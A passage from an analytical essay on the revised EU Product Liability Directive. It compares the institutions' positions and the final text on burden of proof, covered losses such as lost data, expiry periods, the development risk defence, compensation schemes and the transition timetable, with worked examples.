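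The complaint that the burden of proof is reversed has more substance. Jones Day's *Reversal of burden of proof* (2023), a law firm's analysis of the Commission's proposal, found that the presumptions "basically shift the burden of proof" in a number of circumstances. That fairly describes what happens once a presumption applies. But the claimant has to show certain things first, and MedTech Europe gave these safeguards too little weight.

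MedTech Europe also wanted the law to take account of the role of doctors and nurses, who often stand between a device and the patient. Its *Council's position on the proposed Product Liability Directive* (2023) called them "learned intermediaries". The directive has no special rule for them. If a nurse's mistake alone injured the patient with the sedative pump, the manufacturer is not liable. If a defect also contributed, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation, though it can try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

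Other industries also feared litigation. In a joint letter that EuroCommerce (2023) published as the trilogues began, they predicted "immense pressure", particularly on smaller companies, to settle claims without merit. This is plausible where disclosure and expert evidence would cost more than a settlement, but nobody can measure it until courts have applied the new rules to enough cases.

### The consumer organisations' objections

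Consumer organisations wanted the burden of proof reversed. Before the Commission published its proposal, BEUC (2022), which represents consumer groups across Europe, told it that the burden "should be shifted". BEUC's German member, the federation vzbv, made this the first recommendation in *Necessary system update* (2022) and criticised the Commission's draft in *Product liability* for not going far enough.

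The available figures give them some support. The European Parliament's report cites a Commission assessment in which difficulty proving the defect or its link to the damage accounted for 53 per cent of rejected claims. It also cites an earlier evaluation, which found that about 60 per cent of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded. If the two figures describe similar cases, roughly one claim in five failed for lack of proof. Neither figure includes people who never sued because they expected to lose, who may be especially common where the product is complex.

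BEUC's tone changed with the deal, so its 2022 demand does not reflect its view of the final text. In BEUC's *EU to better protect consumers in case defective products cause damage* (2023), deputy director general Ursula Pachl called proof "a key obstacle" for consumers, especially with AI-driven products, and welcomed the decision to ease the burden.

The earlier criticism still applies to people like the patient in the second row of the table, whose pump had a 30 per cent chance of being defective. She gets nothing, even if the uncertainty exists only because no one can interpret the software. Reversing the burden of proof would help her, but it would also make manufacturers pay in many cases where the device was sound but they could not prove it.

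Cost is a more practical weakness. To show that a defect is likely, a patient will often need an expert who can read the manufacturer's files, and the directive does not provide for anyone else to pay the expert. Parliament had proposed letting member states empower consumer protection bodies to represent consumers in gathering evidence, but the negotiators dropped the proposal.

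## Which losses count, for how long, and who bears unknown risks

Someone can prove that a defective product harmed them and still receive nothing if the law does not cover the loss, the deadline has passed, or nobody could have discovered the defect. The table below compares the three institutions' opening positions with the final text. The opening positions come from the Council of the European Union's four-column table, and the final text is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024). Article numbers refer to the published directive.

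| Matter | Commission's proposal | Parliament's report | Council's mandate | Final directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data, Article 6(1)(c) | Covered unless used only for work | Covered if not used for work and the loss exceeds €1,000 | Covered unless used only for work | Covered if not used for work, whatever the amount |
| Psychological harm, Article 6(1)(a) | Covered if medically recognised | Same, but a recital requires serious effects and a court-ordered expert | Covered if medically recognised | Same, but a recital asks for medical certification |
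| Pain and suffering, Article 6(2) | Left to national rules | Left to national rules | Covered where national law compensates it | Covered where national law compensates it |
| Expiry period, Article 17 | 10 years, or 15 for injuries slow to emerge | 10 or 30 years | 10 or 20 years | 10 or 25 years |
| Development risk defence, Articles 11(1)(e) and 18 | Available in every country | Available in every country | Countries may depart from it | Countries may depart from it |
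| Compensation schemes, Article 8(5) | No provision | Allowed, but without public money | No provision | Allowed, preferably without public money |
| Time before the rules apply, Articles 2(1) and 22 | 12 months | 12 months | 30 months, with national laws due after 24 | 24 months |

### Lost files and a freelancer's laptop

The 1985 directive did not mention data. It covered damage to property only if the owner used the property mainly for private purposes, and only above a threshold of 500 ecus, the forerunner of the euro. The revised directive drops the threshold and covers anything a person owns unless they use it only for work.

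Parliament accepted that lost data should count but wanted a new threshold of €1,000, to avoid "litigation in an excessive number of cases". If a defective external drive failed and a specialist charged a family €600 to recover their photographs and videos, the family could have claimed nothing under Parliament's text. Under the final directive they can claim the €600, as they could have under the Commission's and the Council's versions. They cannot claim the price of a new drive, because the directive never covers the defective product itself.

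The family can claim only if they suffered a financial loss. If they can download the files again at no cost, they have no claim. Their claim may be weaker if the photographs are gone for good than if a specialist could have recovered them, because family photographs rarely have a market value. Compensation for distress would depend on national law.

Suppose a freelance translator uses one laptop for work and for her private life, and a charger she bought separately catches fire and destroys it. She can claim for the laptop because she did not use it exclusively for work. She can also claim for her private files, but not for her translations or for a contact list that mixes friends and clients, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes "even if not exclusively so". The Commission and the Council would have covered the contact list.

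The directive therefore covers the machine more broadly than the files on it. If a specialist recovers all the files for a single fee, a court will probably have to decide how much of the fee relates to private ones. The directive leaves the calculation of compensation to national law.

The compromise text from the Council of the European Union uses the fear of excessive litigation to justify excluding professional data, no longer to justify a threshold. The argument suited the threshold better, because a threshold removes only small claims, which may cost more to litigate than they are worth. The exclusion also removes large claims, such as one for a year of the translator's work. But it does protect the provider of a popular online storage service, where a single fault could destroy the records of thousands of freelancers.

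If the laptop's built-in battery had started the fire, the translator could not claim for the laptop, because the manufacturer had fitted the faulty component. The Commission proposed excluding claims for any product damaged by "a defective component of that product", which might have ruled out a claim even if the battery was a replacement from another company. Parliament and the Council limited the exclusion to damage from components that the manufacturer fitted or that were within its control.

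Parliament's recitals would also have encouraged member states to compensate very small businesses for property used only for work. The negotiators left this out.

### Psychological harm, and pain and suffering

All three institutions treated medically recognised psychological harm as a form of personal injury. A cyclist who develops post-traumatic stress disorder after her electric bicycle's brakes fail can therefore claim compensation even if she has no physical injury.

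Parliament tried to narrow this in a recital. It wanted a court-appointed expert to certify the harm, which had to be serious and impossible to resolve without therapy or medical treatment. The milder final recital still calls for medical certification and an effect on the victim's overall health, but the harm need only be of a kind that might require treatment. The cyclist's own doctor may be able to certify the harm, but a few bad nights would not be enough. The article requires only that the harm be medically recognised, so it is unclear whether a court could reject a claim just because there is no certificate.

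The Commission and Parliament defined damage as material losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and left everything else to national rules. The Council added non-material losses, such as pain and suffering, where national law allows compensation for them, and the final text kept this addition. The cyclist can therefore seek money for her distress in the same claim, with the same help with proof. The amount she receives will still vary by country. National law also determines whether her relatives can claim for their own suffering caused by her injury.

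The revised directive no longer lets governments cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The 1985 directive had allowed such caps, provided they were at least 70 million ecus. The Commission proposed to forbid financial ceilings, and neither Parliament nor the Council objected. The change could matter if a fault in one model of car injures thousands of people.

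### Symptoms in year 22

A claimant faces two deadlines. The limitation period gives them three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the business responsible. The institutions agreed on this from the start. The expiry period sets a final deadline, normally ten years after the product went on the market, even if the victim does not yet know of any harm. Starting a lawsuit in time preserves the claim.

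The 1985 directive's ten-year limit on claims had no exception for diseases that take longer to appear. For such injuries, the Commission proposed a limit of 15 years, Parliament 30 and the Council 20. The agreed figure of 25 is halfway between Parliament's and the Council's, and the recitals give no medical reason for it. They justify having a limit at all on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise.

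Suppose an implant goes on the market in January 2027 and slowly releases a metal that damages a patient's nerves. Her first symptoms appear 22 years later, in January 2049. Her right to compensation would have ended in January 2042 under the Commission's proposal and in January 2047 under the Council's mandate, both before she had any symptoms. Parliament's text would have given her until January 2057. The final directive gives her until January 2052.

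She may not be able to use all of that time. If doctors trace the symptoms to the implant only in January 2051, the three-year limitation period would run until 2054, but the expiry period leaves her one year. The expiry period also begins when the implant goes on the market, so any time it spends in a hospital storeroom reduces the time she has to claim.

The longer period applies only if the injury emerged too slowly for the victim to sue within ten years. If a boiler explodes after 11 years, the injured owner has no claim under the directive, because the ten years have passed and the injury was immediately obvious. A patient whose symptoms appear at the end of year nine may have only one year to sue, while a patient whose symptoms appear in year 11 has the full three years. A sympathetic court might find that the first patient could not have identified the cause in time, but the directive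 does not guarantee this.

Parliament wanted to reserve the longer period for victims who had exercised "all due care". The negotiators dropped this condition, which would have let defendants argue, for example, that a victim should have seen a doctor sooner.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development risk defence protects a business that proves the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small manufacturer cannot rely on having missed a published study, and the maker of the sedative pump in the earlier example could not succeed merely by showing that its own engineers could not explain the defect. The Commission's draft reserved the defence for manufacturers, but the final directive extends it to other businesses that may be liable, such as importers.

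Whether a defect was discoverable can be judged by scientific knowledge that emerged after the sale. The final article refers to the time when the product went on the market "or" the period in which it was within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. But the recital refers only to the period of control, which suggests that manufacturers of connected products lose the defence if new scientific knowledge reveals the defect while they can still send updates.

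Supporters of the defence argue that a manufacturer cannot take precautions against a danger that no one can detect, so making the manufacturer pay would not have made the product safer when it was sold. They also argue that insurers would struggle to set a premium for a risk they cannot describe, and that companies might then delay or abandon new medicines that would have helped far more people than they harmed. The recitals justify the defence briefly as a "fair apportionment of risk".

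Opponents reply that the defence undermines the main reason for liability without fault. If manufacturers should pay because they can spread the cost over their prices, they should also pay for harm from dangers nobody knew about. The patient could not foresee the danger either, and is less able to bear the loss. The defence also makes liability depend on whether the manufacturer could have known of the danger, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Opponents often cite thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960 and helped prompt the 1985 directive, because its maker might have tried to use such a defence.

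Opponents of the defence have the stronger argument on principle, but its effect on innovation is an empirical question. Some governments have removed the defence, as the 1985 directive allowed. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, Spain for medicines and food, Hungary for medicines, and France for products derived from the human body, such as blood. Companies still sell new products in Finland and Luxembourg, but these markets are small and companies design few products for them alone, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole EU abolished the defence.

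Germany's liability regime for medicines predates the 1985 directive and can make manufacturers pay for side effects that were unknown when the medicine went on sale. The revised directive leaves such older regimes in place.

### Uniform rules or national choice

The Commission's proposal omitted the option to remove the defence and required full harmonisation, which together would have made the defence available in every member state. In its recitals, the Commission justified harmonisation generally on the grounds that differences between national laws can distort competition and give people unequal protection. A drug company would have faced the same risk in Spain as in Italy, but patients would have had less protection in Spain, where they could already claim for undiscoverable defects in medicines. Parliament did not propose to restore the option.

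In its mandate, the Council said that countries should be able to continue their existing arrangements because some member states might consider that the development-risk defence limits "unduly the protection of natural persons". The compromise text adopted the Council's article almost unchanged.

A government that wants to keep an existing departure only has to send its text to the Commission within 24 months of the directive's entry into force. It does not have to justify the departure. A new one must meet three conditions:

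- It applies only to specific categories of products.
- A public interest objective, such as public health, justifies it.
- It is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for achieving the objective and goes no further than necessary.

A government that wants vaccine manufacturers, for example, to pay for side effects that nobody could have discovered must send the Commission its draft measure and explain how it meets the conditions. The Commission informs the other member states and has six months to give an opinion, taking their comments into account. The government must wait until the opinion arrives or the six months end. The opinion is not binding, so the Commission can delay the measure but cannot veto it at this stage. Under the 1985 directive, the basic waiting period was nine months, but governments did not have to limit the measure to particular products.

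The same conditions apply to amendments. Read literally, this means Finland can keep its rule for all products, but must limit the rule to specific categories if it amends it. That gives Finland and Luxembourg a reason not to amend their laws.

The final directive is less predictable for businesses than the Commission's proposal. A company selling across the EU must still check each country's rules, and countries may add new exceptions. But the conditions make it difficult for any other country to remove the defence entirely.

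### Victims with nobody to sue

A right to compensation is worth little if the manufacturer no longer exists. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which had filled breast implants with unapproved silicone, went into liquidation in 2010, leaving thousands of women little prospect of payment from it. The longer expiry period makes this problem more common, since many companies will not survive for 25 years.

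Parliament proposed a clause on schemes to compensate people who cannot obtain compensation otherwise because no business is liable, or because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states could use existing schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, but these "shall not be funded by public revenues", though an industry levy would have been acceptable.

Neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed such a clause. The negotiators accepted it but softened the ban, so that schemes should "preferably" not use public money. A recital in the compromise text leaves little of the ban in practice, because it lets member states choose public or private funding.

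The clause allows member states to set up compensation schemes but does not require them to, so it creates no right to payment. Its main value is to make clear that full harmonisation does not prevent such schemes. A scheme could also help people whose claims fail because of the development risk defence, since no business is liable to them either. The directive does not cover wider systems such as social security and health insurance, or the schemes in some countries that pay for harm from medicines that are not defective.

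### Twelve, 24 or 30 months

The Commission wanted the new rules to apply 12 months after the directive entered into force, and Parliament agreed. The Council's mandate gave governments 24 months to pass their laws and businesses another six before the rules applied. The compromise gave governments 24 months and applied the rules from the end of that period. The directive entered into force in December 2024, which set the application date in December 2026. The rules would have applied from December 2025 under the Commission's timetable and from June 2027 under the Council's.

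The Council's extra six months would have given companies time to study the national laws. Without those months, companies had only about six weeks to study Germany's. Many countries would probably have missed a 12-month deadline, since most were late even with 24 months, although governments might have worked faster with less time.

The length of the transition matters because products sold during it remain under the old rules permanently. Suppose a manufacturer puts one implant on the market on 8 December 2026 and an identical one the next day, and both cause an illness that takes 12 years to appear. The patient with the later implant can still claim, but the other patient's right under the 1985 rules will have ended in December 2036, two years before the first symptoms.
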